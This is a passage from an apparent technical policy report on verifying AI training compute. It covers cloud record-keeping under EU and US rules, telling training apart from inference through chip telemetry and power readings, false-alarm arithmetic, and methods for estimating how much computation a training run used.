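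Article 91 allows the Commission to demand the documentation from the developer, and any further information it needs to check compliance. A developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. Developers based elsewhere must generally appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets the same period for companies that sign it.

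These provisions preserve the developer's compute totals for much longer than the evidence behind them. Annex XI does not mention invoices, power readings or job records, so a developer could hold a ten-year-old compute figure that nobody can check any more. The duties also fall on developers, not on the cloud companies that rent them chips, even though Erben and colleagues say one advantage of compute thresholds is that cloud companies might be able to verify usage without seeing trade secrets.

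Developers of models released under an open-source licence do not have to produce the Annex XI documentation unless the model counts as posing systemic risk. A developer that wrongly places an open model below the systemic-risk threshold may therefore have no documentation that would reveal the mistake.

The United States came close to regulating cloud companies directly. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed the reporting rules that the 2023 executive order had called for. The proposal would also have required cloud companies to verify the identity of all foreign customers and keep those records for two years after a customer closed or last used an account. Heim and colleagues supported checks on the largest users but noted criticism that identifying every foreign customer would threaten privacy, burden American companies and do little against cyberattacks. They also wanted to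 include domestic customers who used enough compute, but the proposal left out domestic customers entirely.

The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order a year later. The duty to report training runs depended on that order. The identity checks were also based on a January 2021 order on cyberattacks, and their status is less clear.

Since then, American record-keeping duties have grown out of export controls. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires applicants for certain chip-export licences to list any remote users who are based in China or seven other countries or territories, or who belong to companies from those places. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires suppliers to obtain a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas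 data centre if they know the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau, China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that were already serving such companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed used in export law. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take about 386 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, so a customer that performs that much training in a few months is well above the limit. The limit applies to the capacity a customer can use, not the computation it performs. The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social networks.

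It affects records indirectly. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the bureau expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve this before shipping the chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the law defines "knowledge" to include being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by avoiding the question.

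The export regulations generally require companies to keep such records for five years and produce them when the bureau asks. An auditor could use them to find out who had access to a large cluster abroad. The records would not show whether the customer trained anything, and the rule does not apply to most of the world's AI developers.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that the bureau also maintains that renting this computing power to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. Lawyers dispute this. The bureau had advised in 2009 and 2014 that cloud computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, adds that the bureau had campaigned for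 a new statute, apparently because it believed it lacked the power to regulate such services.

If the bureau's view prevails, investigators may want to examine rentals from late 2023. Monitoring data from October 2023 would have disappeared by early 2025 under AWS's current schedule, and by late 2025 under Google's. Unless someone had copied the data elsewhere, investigators would have to rely mainly on contracts, invoices and customer files. These could show who rented the chips, which is the main question under this rule, but would be much less useful for proving that a particular model was trained on them.

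None of these European or American rules requires a cloud company to keep power or chip readings from a training run, so each company decides how long to store them.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Keeping more records would expose customers to several risks. The most obvious is the exposure of personal data, such as identity documents and login histories. Heim and colleagues answer that regulators need to examine only the few companies that use enough compute to train leading models. European privacy law protects individuals much more strongly than companies, so a record-keeping duty limited to these customers would affect relatively little protected information. This is a good argument against identifying every cloud customer, as the 2024 proposal would have required, but it does less to address the risks to the large developers themselves.

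Developers are more likely to worry about trade secrets. Detailed chip readings could reveal when a company began a new run, how efficiently it trains and perhaps something about the model's design. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models and rent out chips, so a developer's cloud provider may also be its competitor. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that readings can expose details about a customer's data even when they contain none of it. They want providers to specify in their contracts what they collect, how they store it and what they may use it for.

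They also propose that providers keep the detailed records and give regulators only general usage figures on request. The details would become available for enforcement or legal proceedings, and a provider would report a customer only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. This would prevent a government from building a large archive of commercial secrets, but a hacker might still steal the records from the provider, or a court might order their release.

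Foreign customers have an additional concern, which is that a cloud provider's home government may obtain their data. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services when directed. In 2022, the American government used its foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. The EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements on transferring personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues suggest that American cloud companies could report on a customer to the government of the allied country where it is based, which would then share some of the information with the American government. This could work between the United States and Germany, for example, but it would do little for customers in countries that the American government does not trust.

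Preserving detailed readings only after a specific suspicion arises would be less intrusive, but an authority would have to act within 15 days to save AWS's one-minute values and within 63 days to save the five-minute ones. Many signs that might prompt an investigation, such as a surprisingly capable model, appear only after the developer has trained and released the model, when those values may already be gone. Automatic retention for the largest customers, with the details sealed until an authority shows cause, would avoid this problem. For a run like the one in the example, the provider would store a few hundred gigabytes of power readings for perhaps two or three years.

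## Telling training from other work

Suppose a cloud provider did keep one power reading per second from each of the 6,400 chips in the earlier example. An auditor could see that the chips had been heavily used for 90 days, but the customer could still say it had used them to run a chatbot. Checking that claim requires workload classification, which means deciding from measurements whether a machine was training a model, running one or doing something else.

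In the laboratory, researchers are now good at telling ordinary training from other work. But most of their methods need readings that companies don't normally store, and even a fairly accurate test produces many false alarms when large training runs are rare.

### The pattern that training leaves

Each update in a training run depends on the last, so thousands of chips calculate, exchange results and start again together. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models how this affects electricity demand. Kimpson and colleagues, who later used the model to test a detector, describe a cycle of roughly one second. The chips calculate for 55–80% of the cycle, then power drops by about 30% while they synchronise.

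These swings are large because the chips' power draw changes at the same time. If 6,400 chips each swing by 200 watts together, the total swings by 1.28 megawatts. If they swung at unrelated times, the changes would mostly cancel out. The sum of independent variations grows only with the square root of their number, so the total would typically vary by about 80 times one chip's swing, or 16 kilowatts.

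Training also keeps chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, while demand for a chatbot rises and falls with its users' daily routines. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports measurements of the power that chips drew during the development of Olmo 3, a family of open language models. Its totals for pre-training the larger, 32-billion-parameter model imply an average of about 650 watts per H100 over roughly a million chip-hours, compared with the chip's limit of 700 watts.

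A large training run moves far more data between its chips than it takes in from outside the cluster. For example, a run of 10^25 FLOP could train 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. At two bytes per parameter, the chips would have to combine about 200 gigabytes of corrections to the weights at every update. The training text, at about four bytes per token, is only 68 terabytes for the whole run. Spread over 90 days, that is less than 9 megabytes per second for the whole cluster, about as much as a good home broadband connection carries. A chatbot service may not move much more text than this, but it exchanges that text with many users, at times they choose.

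Activity within each chip also helps distinguish training from inference, which involves no backward pass or weight update. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found the weight update the easiest part to recognise. The chip's power dips briefly and deeply during the update, probably because the chip spends most of that time waiting for data from memory.

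### How reinforcement learning blurs the pattern

Much of this applies poorly to reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate the answers it learns from. *RollPacker* (2025), which proposes a way to speed up such training, describes a test with a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 chips. Generating answers took about 70% of the time in each step. Chip use peaked near 80%, then fell to zero on chips that had finished their short answers and were waiting for other chips to finish the longest ones.

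For Olmo 3, one group of chips generated the answers and another adjusted the weights. Morrison and colleagues estimate that the generating chips drew about 600 watts each, and describe this work as functionally identical to serving a model to users. The chips that adjusted the weights drew only 130–220 watts, because they spent about three quarters of the time waiting for answers. An auditor who looked at each chip separately would probably label the first group as inference and might take the second for lightly used machines.

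*Singularity-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build other agents, includes a small example of the same contrast. An agent kept all four of its chips busy fairly consistently when it pre-trained a model, but used them in short bursts for reinforcement learning. Each task had only one session, so this is weak evidence about how large companies use their clusters.

The misclassified share can be large. In the training stages specific to Olmo's larger reasoning model, generating answers used 87% of the energy. An auditor would do better to treat the chips that generate answers and the chips that update the weights as one job. The generating chips repeatedly need the newest weights, about 64 gigabytes for a model of this size, whereas a company serving a finished model has little reason to keep replacing its weights. Network records might show these transfers.

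None of the classification experiments below tested this idea. Their training jobs were ordinary training and fine-tuning, so their accuracy figures do not apply to reinforcement learning.

### Experiments with chip readings

Much of the early work used the MIT Supercloud, a research cluster. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, published readings from 3,430 AI jobs that they had labelled by hand. The readings were taken about nine times a second and covered seven properties of each chip, including its power, temperature and memory use. The challenge was to identify the type of neural network from one minute of readings. A random forest, a program that combines the answers of many decision trees, was right 93% of the time when the minute came from the middle of a job. When given the first minute instead, the best random forest was right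 83% of the time, possibly because most jobs begin by loading data in much the same way.

Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, raised the accuracy above 95% by using readings from the whole job. They divided each record into 100 or 1,000 periods and gave the program only the average or the spread of the readings in each period.

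The 95% figure measures how well the programs told one network from another, not how well they told training from inference. The labelled jobs covered ten network architectures in 26 variants, and all of them were training jobs. The test was also easier than it looks, because many jobs used several chips and Weiss and colleagues divided the 19,481 chip records, not the jobs, between learning and testing. A program could therefore be tested on a job after learning from a neighbouring chip's record of the same job.

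In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether an auditor could distinguish training from other work. They read nine counters on Nvidia chips once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and the data moving in and out. Reading these counters does not slow the chip or give access to the customer's code, data or weights. The experiment covered 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine chip models, from a laptop processor to the B200. Besides training and inference, the workloads included cryptocurrency mining, video processing and scientific simulations.

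Their random forest classified 30-second periods with 98.2% accuracy. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. Accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99% when they tested the classifier on a chip model it had not learned from, so a regulator might not need a new classifier for every chip. When tested on disguises it had not learned from, the classifier detected at least 90% of training for 15 of the 20 kinds, but only 43–87% for the hardest.

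The largest machines in the experiment had eight chips, so the results may understate how well a classifier could detect training on a real cluster. Traffic between chips gives a classifier more evidence, and the program caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training that used several chips. But a commercial cluster runs a much wider variety of work than the researchers could test, and some of it may look like training.

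### Experiments with current and power

The operator's software reports the chip counters, so the operator could falsify them. An instrument outside the chip avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples at ten million readings per second. The samples covered 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. A classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models absent from its training data.

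They also recorded 680 samples of disguised training. A classifier trained on other disguises caught at least 99% of training under three of the four kinds of disguise and 48–88% under the fourth. Adding a check for the weight update raised the fourth figure to at least 98%. However, every training sample contained at least one complete update, and a five-second sample from a run with longer cycles might not.

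A different approach is to learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings and a small model of 168 million parameters. The detector learned only from recordings of the chip idling, processing prompts and generating text. It still flagged at least 99.9% of the periods that contained training, and caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference. It did equally well against each of the five disguises tested, although none of them adapted to the detector.

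An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something its operator had not declared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI. This is the right behaviour for an agreement that requires operators to declare everything, but it would produce many pointless inquiries under a law that applies only to large training runs.

The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It raised none during the 29 minutes of declared inference, but that test was too short to rule out a rate of six an hour. Even at one alarm per 8.8 hours, separate monitors on 6,400 chips would raise about 730 alarms an hour in total. An auditor looking for large runs could ignore most of these, because a large run should set off alarms on thousands of chips at once.

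An auditor should record permitted work over several sessions, because a reference from a single session flagged 29% of honest text generation on other days. If the recordings omit a type of permitted work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, and the auditor will notice the mistake. But if the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor may later accept training without any sign of a fault. The auditor therefore has to supervise the recording and then test the monitor with work that it should flag.

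Both experiments that measured current used a probe on a single chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by Kimpson and colleagues, describes a method designed to use one meter for a whole facility. It looks for the cycle of about one second that the chips produce together. In a real run, the length of this cycle drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses it. The method instead divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second windows, measures how strong each frequency is in each window, and looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually.

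The detection rate of at least 96%, with 1% false alarms, is for a meter that takes 20 readings a second and does not average them. Detection stays at about 90% or more if the meter takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. It falls to 33% with one reading a second, and averaging over a full second lowers it to 32% because the high and low parts of the cycle cancel. Only the most extreme disguises helped the operator, and the one that escaped detection most often required about 93% more computation to train a small model equally well.

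All of these readings came from a simulation. The training part is based on published measurements, but the researchers built the inference part themselves and had no real data to check it against. The simulated facility also devoted 90% of its AI power to one job. One run would be harder to pick out in a building that several large customers share.

They did not simulate a facility that smooths its power completely, which may be the most serious gap. Operators have good reason to smooth the load, because the swings from training can damage equipment and destabilise the grid. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes a rack power supply that spreads a sudden 80% drop in a rack's power over tens of seconds. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a cluster of about 83,000 chips where smoothing software removed the training pulses completely and reduced performance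 by less than 3%.

If a battery or power supply smooths the power draw, an auditor can put another meter between it and the chips, but this will not help if software on the chips does the smoothing. A flat power reading is therefore poor evidence that no training took place, and it does not show that the operator meant to hide anything.

### What works on stored records

An auditor who arrives after a run can use these methods only if somebody recorded suitable readings at the time.

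| Method | Readings it needs | Would ordinary stored logs be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the network type (MIT Supercloud) | About nine per second, or summaries made from them | Yes, on a cluster that logs this often, but it does not separate training from inference |
| Nine chip counters | One per second | Only if the provider kept the original readings |
| Facility power | At least two per second, averaged over half a second or less | Generally not; needs a suitable meter |
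| Current to each chip | Tens of thousands per second or more | No; needs a probe on the chip |
| Current compared with declared work | About 200,000 per second in the test | No; needs a probe, a declaration and reference recordings |

The chip-counter method comes closest to working on ordinary records, because many operators already collect similar data. But cloud monitoring services merge or delete their most detailed readings long before most audits would begin. Rahman and Tajdari's program classifies 30-second periods, so a log with one value per minute has only one value for every two periods.

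Normal power logs are also too coarse for the facility method. In the 83,000-chip cluster, the power supplies average each reading over one second, and the monitoring system saves a value only every few seconds. Both intervals are too long, but finer readings would need little storage. One facility meter taking 20 readings a second, the rate in most of the simulations, would produce about 1.2 gigabytes in 90 days at eight bytes per reading.

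Current probes produce far more data. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier worked almost as well with one reading in 256, or about 39,000 per second. Even at that rate, two-byte readings from 6,400 chips over 90 days would fill about 3.9 petabytes, nearly 10,000 times as much as the one-per-second power readings. Storing all of it seems unrealistic for an audit that may never happen, but an operator could save short samples taken at random times.

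An auditor using the method based on declared work could, in principle, record the reference after the run and compare it with a saved trace, if the same chips were still available. But the researcher showed only that the pattern of text generation stayed stable over five days. Nobody has shown that a reference made a year later would still match.

Hourly averages allow rough classification. They are frequent enough to show the daily rise and fall of a service with users in one region, so a flat line for 90 days would be evidence against a claim that the chips were serving those users. The MIT results suggest that such summaries may contain more information than one would expect. In that experiment, 100 averages per job were enough to identify a network, and a 90-day record has far more hourly values than that. But somebody would have to repeat the experiment with both training and inference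 before an auditor could rely on the result.

### When most alarms are false

Consider a provider whose records cover 10,000 workloads, of which 10 are large training runs. A test is right 95% of the time on training runs and on everything else. It will flag 9 or 10 of the large runs, and also 5% of the other 9,990 workloads, which is about 500. The chance that a flagged workload is really a large training run is

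(T × d) / (T × d + N × f)

where T is the number of large training runs, d the share of them that the test detects, N the number of other workloads and f the share of those that it wrongly flags. Here that gives 9.5 / (9.5 + 499.5), or just under 2%. An auditor who treated each flag as an accusation would be wrong about 98% of the time.

Even with a better classifier, the test would wrongly flag about 306 workloads if the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured for short periods also applied to whole workloads. The auditor gains much more by first removing workloads that are too small to matter than by improving the classifier.

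At 60% utilisation and with 8-bit numbers, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 2.3 million H100-hours. Suppose the bills show that only 100 of the 10,000 workloads used that much, including all ten training runs. Applied only to those 100, the test wrongly flags about five workloads instead of 500.

| Method | Innocent workloads flagged | Large runs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
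| One test, 95% right on both groups | 500 | 9.5 | 2% |
| One test with 98.9% detection and 3.06% false alarms | 306 | 9.9 | 3% |
| Two independent 95% tests that must agree | 25 | 9.0 | 27% |
| Size filter, then one 95% test | 4.5 | 9.5 | 68% |
| Size filter, then two independent 95% tests | 0.2 | 9.0 | 98% |

(The fractions are averages over many such groups of workloads.)

The filter should use bills or other records of chip-hours, because power is a poor guide to the amount of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that, in the worst case, a power reading from an Nvidia A100 could not rule out hidden computation greater than the chip's full capacity at its declared settings. A size filter also fails if a customer's run appears in the records as several smaller jobs. Rahman and Tajdari point out that detecting such runs depends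 on whether each provider can classify the work on its own chips.

Using a second source removes many false alarms but also misses a few more real runs. The figures in the table assume that the two sources make unrelated mistakes. If the second test also flags half of the innocent workloads flagged by the first, 250 remain instead of 25. Two instruments that both detect a regular power cycle will tend to make the same mistakes, so network records, job scheduler entries or an interview with an engineer would be a better check on a power reading than another power reading.

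The length of a large run also helps the auditor. Ninety days contain 25,920 five-minute periods. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a facility that did no training would produce about 260 flagged periods, while a training run detected 96% of the time would produce nearly 25,000. If the errors are random, an auditor could easily tell the two apart. The auditor could still mistake another workload for training if it resembled training for its entire length.

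Some legitimate workloads may resemble training. Kimpson and colleagues note that a company processing a large batch of prompts, with no users waiting, can produce a regular cycle like that of training. Such jobs can also be big enough to pass a size filter. For example, the Olmo developers used about 4.9 million chip-hours on a separate supercomputer, with different, slower chips, to generate synthetic training data.

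A correct "training" label can also mislead, because it doesn't show whether the chips worked on one large model or hundreds of small ones. Of the 8.34 million chip-hours used to build the Olmo 3 models themselves, 82% went to experiments, failed runs and other development work, most of which a classifier would correctly label as training. To tell one large run from many small ones, an auditor needs to know which chips exchanged data with each other.

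How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after a workload is flagged. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability, so its user can set the threshold for flagging a workload. They expect a regulator searching for secret training to accept more false alarms than a cloud company that does not want to offend its customers. An auditor with 14 flagged workloads left after a size filter could ask each customer for an explanation. A customer that claims to have spent three months generating synthetic data, for example, should be able to produce the data.

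## Estimating how much computation was done

An auditor who has identified a workload as training still has to find out whether it was large enough for a threshold to apply. Heim and colleagues introduced the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computation a customer did on a cluster and, where the records allow, assigning it to particular workloads. The total is useful even if the auditor can't divide it among workloads. If a customer did 6 × 10^24 FLOP in total on its rented chips, no run on those chips alone reached 10^25 FLOP.

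### The theoretical budget

The quickest way to estimate the computation is to put the chip-hours from a bill into the hardware formula, with an assumed utilisation. Heim and colleagues call the result a theoretical compute budget, because it describes what the customer could have done with the chips. A customer that rented 4,000 H100s for 90 days had 8.64 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, that gives about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly above the EU's threshold.

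This estimate is an upper limit only if the assumed utilisation is also an upper limit. A skilled developer might reach 60% utilisation, and using 8-bit numbers would double the chips' speed. With both, the same rented chips could perform 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP. An auditor who wants to rule out a large run should therefore assume the highest plausible utilisation and speed, even though typical values give a better estimate of how much computation was actually done.

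The choice of peak speed also matters, because Nvidia publishes several for the same chip. It lists separate speeds for 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, and doubles them for networks in which half the weights are zero in a regular pattern that the chip can skip. Heim and colleagues calculate that 10^26 operations in 90 days would take around 60,000 H100s at 34% utilisation. With a peak of 10^15 operations per second, the formula gives about 38,000, so their figure implies a peak of roughly 6 × 10^14.

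Even a correct budget is only an upper limit for any single run, because other work or idle time may have taken up part of it. Development work took 82% of the chip-hours for Olmo 3, so a budget calculated from all the hours would be more than five times what the final runs used.

Network plans can lower the upper limit of the estimate. If the 4,000 chips were in two clusters of 2,000 with no fast link between them, an ordinary training run could have used only half of them.

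An upper limit on the computation done in one rental does not limit the total used to train the model, since the developer may also have trained it elsewhere. Heim and colleagues therefore want cloud companies to estimate the rate of computation as well as the total. A run of 10^25 FLOP over 90 days proceeds at about 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP per second. If the developer moved it to a new provider every 30 days, each provider would record only a third of the total, but the rate it recorded would be high enough to pass the threshold within three months.

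### The empirical budget

With readings from the machines, an auditor can replace the assumed utilisation with a measured one. Heim and colleagues call this an empirical budget.

The most direct measurements come from counters on the chip that record how many instructions it carried out. The standard utilisation figure in Nvidia's software is less suitable because it measures the share of time in which the chip was running any program. It can be 100% while the chip calculates at a third of its peak speed. In that case, an auditor who multiplied the figure by the peak speed would overestimate the computation threefold.

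Memory traffic is harder to convert into FLOP. When a model generates text for a single user, the chip fetches each weight, typically two bytes, and performs about two operations with it, or about one FLOP per byte. In training, the chip can use each fetched weight for many tokens, so it may perform hundreds of operations per byte. An auditor who doesn't know whether the chip was training a model or generating text could therefore misestimate the computation by a factor of several hundred.

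Power draw does not rise in proportion to computation, so Heim and colleagues suggest calibrating the relationship between the two for each type of device. Traffic between machines is useful mainly for deciding which chips' computation to add together.

Hourly averages are enough to estimate total computation, because the total is the average rate multiplied by the time elapsed. Erben and colleagues would accept averages for a whole cluster. At 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, and separate logs for every chip would be unwieldy.

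Computation is harder to estimate when two programs share a chip, because the usual readings don't separate them. If one program trains a model with 16-bit numbers while another serves a model with 8-bit numbers, the auditor can't tell how much of the activity to count at each peak speed. Erben and colleagues recommend using the faster, 8-bit peak for everything. This may overestimate the total, which they accept because the aim is to avoid missing a risky model. They also expect such sharing to be rare in the largest runs.

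An empirical budget is still only an upper limit on the compute used by one run, because it includes safety tests, work repeated after a crash and small jobs that ran alongside the main one. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for deciding what developers should count, meant to make the figures hard to game without discouraging risk management. These aims conflict, because counting safety tests gives a developer close to a threshold a reason to run fewer of them, while excluding them gives it a reason to describe other work as safety testing.

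### Comparing the hardware and parameter estimates

An auditor who also knows the size of the model and its training data can use them to calculate the compute again and compare the two estimates. Under Erben and colleagues' test, a twofold difference can be innocent, but a difference of more than tenfold is evidence of a breach.

DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model for anyone to make the comparison. Its technical report gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion training tokens and about 2.8 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips but the same peak speed. The parameter formula gives

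6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

which is a third of the EU's threshold. The chip-hours come to about 10^10 seconds, so each chip performed 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second on average. That is 33% of the 16-bit peak, well within the usual range of 20–60%.

But DeepSeek did most of the heavy calculation with 8-bit numbers, and the same speed is only 16% of the 8-bit peak. Since some of the work used 16-bit numbers, the true utilisation lies between the 8-bit and 16-bit figures. Neither figure is suspicious, particularly as the parameter formula leaves out some of the work. The chip-hours also fit the cluster DeepSeek described, whose 2,048 chips would supply them in about 57 days.

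An auditor who had only the chip-hours would be much less certain:

| Assumed utilisation | Estimate with the 16-bit peak | Estimate with the 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 40% | 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 60% | 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |

The estimates vary sixfold, although nobody disputes the number of hours. The highest would put V3 above the EU's threshold. An auditor should therefore find out the number format before refining anything else.

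The tenfold test catches only gross discrepancies. Suppose a developer declares a model with V3's parameters and tokens, but its cloud bill lists 14 million chip-hours instead of 2.8 million. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, those chip-hours imply 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twice the EU's threshold. The developer would still pass the test, because this is only about six times the declared figure. The implied utilisation is more revealing, because the declared work would have used only 6.5% of the chips' 16-bit peak. The developer might have an innocent explanation, such as a long series of failed runs, but it should be able to produce records of them.

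Reinforcement learning can create a large gap between estimated and actual computation even when the developer is honest. Suppose a model generates four equally long answers for each one that the developer uses to adjust the weights. With P parameters, the adjustment takes 6P operations per token, and generating the four answers takes 2P for each, or 8P. The true total is 14P per token used for training, but an auditor who applied the parameter formula only to those tokens would get 6P.

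The hardware estimate, by contrast, is too high, because chips often generate text at low utilisation. If they reach 40% when adjusting the weights but only 5% when generating, an auditor who assumed 40% throughout would get 70P. The two estimates would differ by a factor of nearly 12, even though every input was true. The percentages are illustrative, but gaps like this are why an auditor should compare the formulas separately for each stage of training. Erben and colleagues advise a more detailed calculation when the two estimates diverge, and would let a regulator demand the inputs to each.

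They suggest a third estimate, based on the energy used in training, which developers must document under the AI Act. Suppose a developer reports 5 gigawatt-hours. If this covers only the chips, and each drew 650 watts, the chips ran for a total of 7.7 million hours and could have performed 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If it also covers cooling and the rest of the servers, at an assumed total of one kilowatt per chip, the estimate falls to 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. An auditor therefore has to ask what the energy figure includes, because this determines whether the run appears to be above or below the threshold.

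All three estimates may rest on figures from the same developer, as both estimates for V3 do, so Erben and colleagues look to cloud companies for independent figures. But about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments. As an alternative, Erben and colleagues suggest encouraging developers to request the data from their cloud providers and submit it as proof of compliance.

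### Working backwards from a model's performance

An auditor with access to a model can estimate its training compute from benchmark scores, without records from the developer. The auditor converts the scores into an estimate of test loss (the model's average error in predicting unseen text), then looks up how much compute usually produces that loss. Erben and colleagues suggest this method for spot checks on models that developers have declared to be well below the threshold.

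Estimates of compute based on a model's loss are imprecise partly because loss falls very slowly as compute rises. In a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues, loss was roughly proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by only about 11%. A small error in the loss therefore produces a large error in the compute estimate. If the auditor's estimate of the loss is 2% too low, the estimate of compute will be about 50% too high. Converting test scores to loss adds further error.

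Developers also differ in how much capability they get from the same amount of compute. A model can score higher by "thinking" for longer when it answers, without using more training compute. It can also learn from the outputs of a stronger model, a technique called distillation. The December 2026 ChinaTalk newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. Besides distillation, they benefit from efficiency improvements that American companies have already shown to work.

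Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, so it more than doubles in those seven months. An auditor who estimated a close follower's compute from the leaders' past scores and compute would probably overestimate it by at least that factor.

A model that performs as if it had been trained with 50 times its declared compute is still worth investigating, but a threefold gap is very weak evidence of undeclared compute. If the operator never lets outsiders use the model, the auditor has no test scores to base an estimate on.

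### Accounting by elimination

Scher and Thiergart describe an argument that starts with all the chips, rather than with a suspected run as in the methods above. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors verify as much of it as they can. The operator then shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run, so nobody has to find such a run or know what it would look like.

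The argument requires a very complete register. A fleet of 100,000 H100s running for a year at 40% utilisation can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If the inspectors verify 99% of this as permitted work, the remaining 1% is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for one run above the EU's threshold. In general, the share of chip time that is enough for a run of C FLOP is

r = C / (N × H × L × U)

where N is now the number of chips in the whole fleet, H their peak speed, L the length of the period and U the utilisation that a hidden run could achieve.

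| H100s in the fleet | FLOP in a year at 40% | Share enough for 10^25 FLOP | Share enough for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 7.9% | 79% |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 0.79% | 7.9% |
| 1,200,000 | 1.5 × 10^28 | 0.066% | 0.66% |

Accounting for enough chip time to rule out a single run at the European threshold looks achievable for a company with 10,000 chips, but for one with a million, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9% of it. A hidden run using 8-bit numbers at 60% utilisation would need only a third of the chip-time shares in the table. Shorter accounting periods don't solve the problem, because an operator could save the model at the end of one period and continue training it in the next.

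The distribution of the missing time also matters. For the fleet of 100,000, 1% of a year could be 1,000 chips running continuously, or the whole fleet running for about three and a half days. An operator could train a model either way. The same total could also consist of unexplained gaps of a few minutes, scattered across the chips at unrelated times. These would be of little use because the chips in a training run have to work together. An operator with many small gaps in its register could make a stronger case that they did not hide a training run by showing when and where they occurred.

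Idle time is probably the easiest part to verify. An operator's claim that 7% of its chips were broken, switched off or waiting for work may be true, but in a fleet of 100,000, those chips could have performed about 9 × 10^25 FLOP over a year. A power meter can support the claim, since idle chips draw much less power than busy ones.

To verify the rest, Scher and Thiergart consider rerunning some of the declared work, classifying it from measurements, and giving inspectors temporary access to the code so they can collect correctly labelled examples. They find limits on the links between chips especially promising. In their example, 128 chips are connected to each other by fast links and to the outside by only a slow one.

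If the slow connection carries 10 megabytes per second, it can carry 2.5 million tokens per second at four bytes per token, which is plenty for 128 chips serving a chatbot. But training a model with 100 billion parameters requires exchanging 200 gigabytes at every update, which would take more than five and a half hours. The 128 chips could still train a smaller model by themselves, but at 40% utilisation they would perform only about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. Inspectors could leave these chips out of the calculation without knowing what each one did, as long as the limit on the connection stayed in place.

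Training methods that exchange less data would weaken this limit. They also make it risky to ignore small data centres, since Scher and Thiergart think several sites of around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Rerunning work would require a data centre that both sides trust not to leak their secrets. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifying the absence of large runs "appears difficult" overall.

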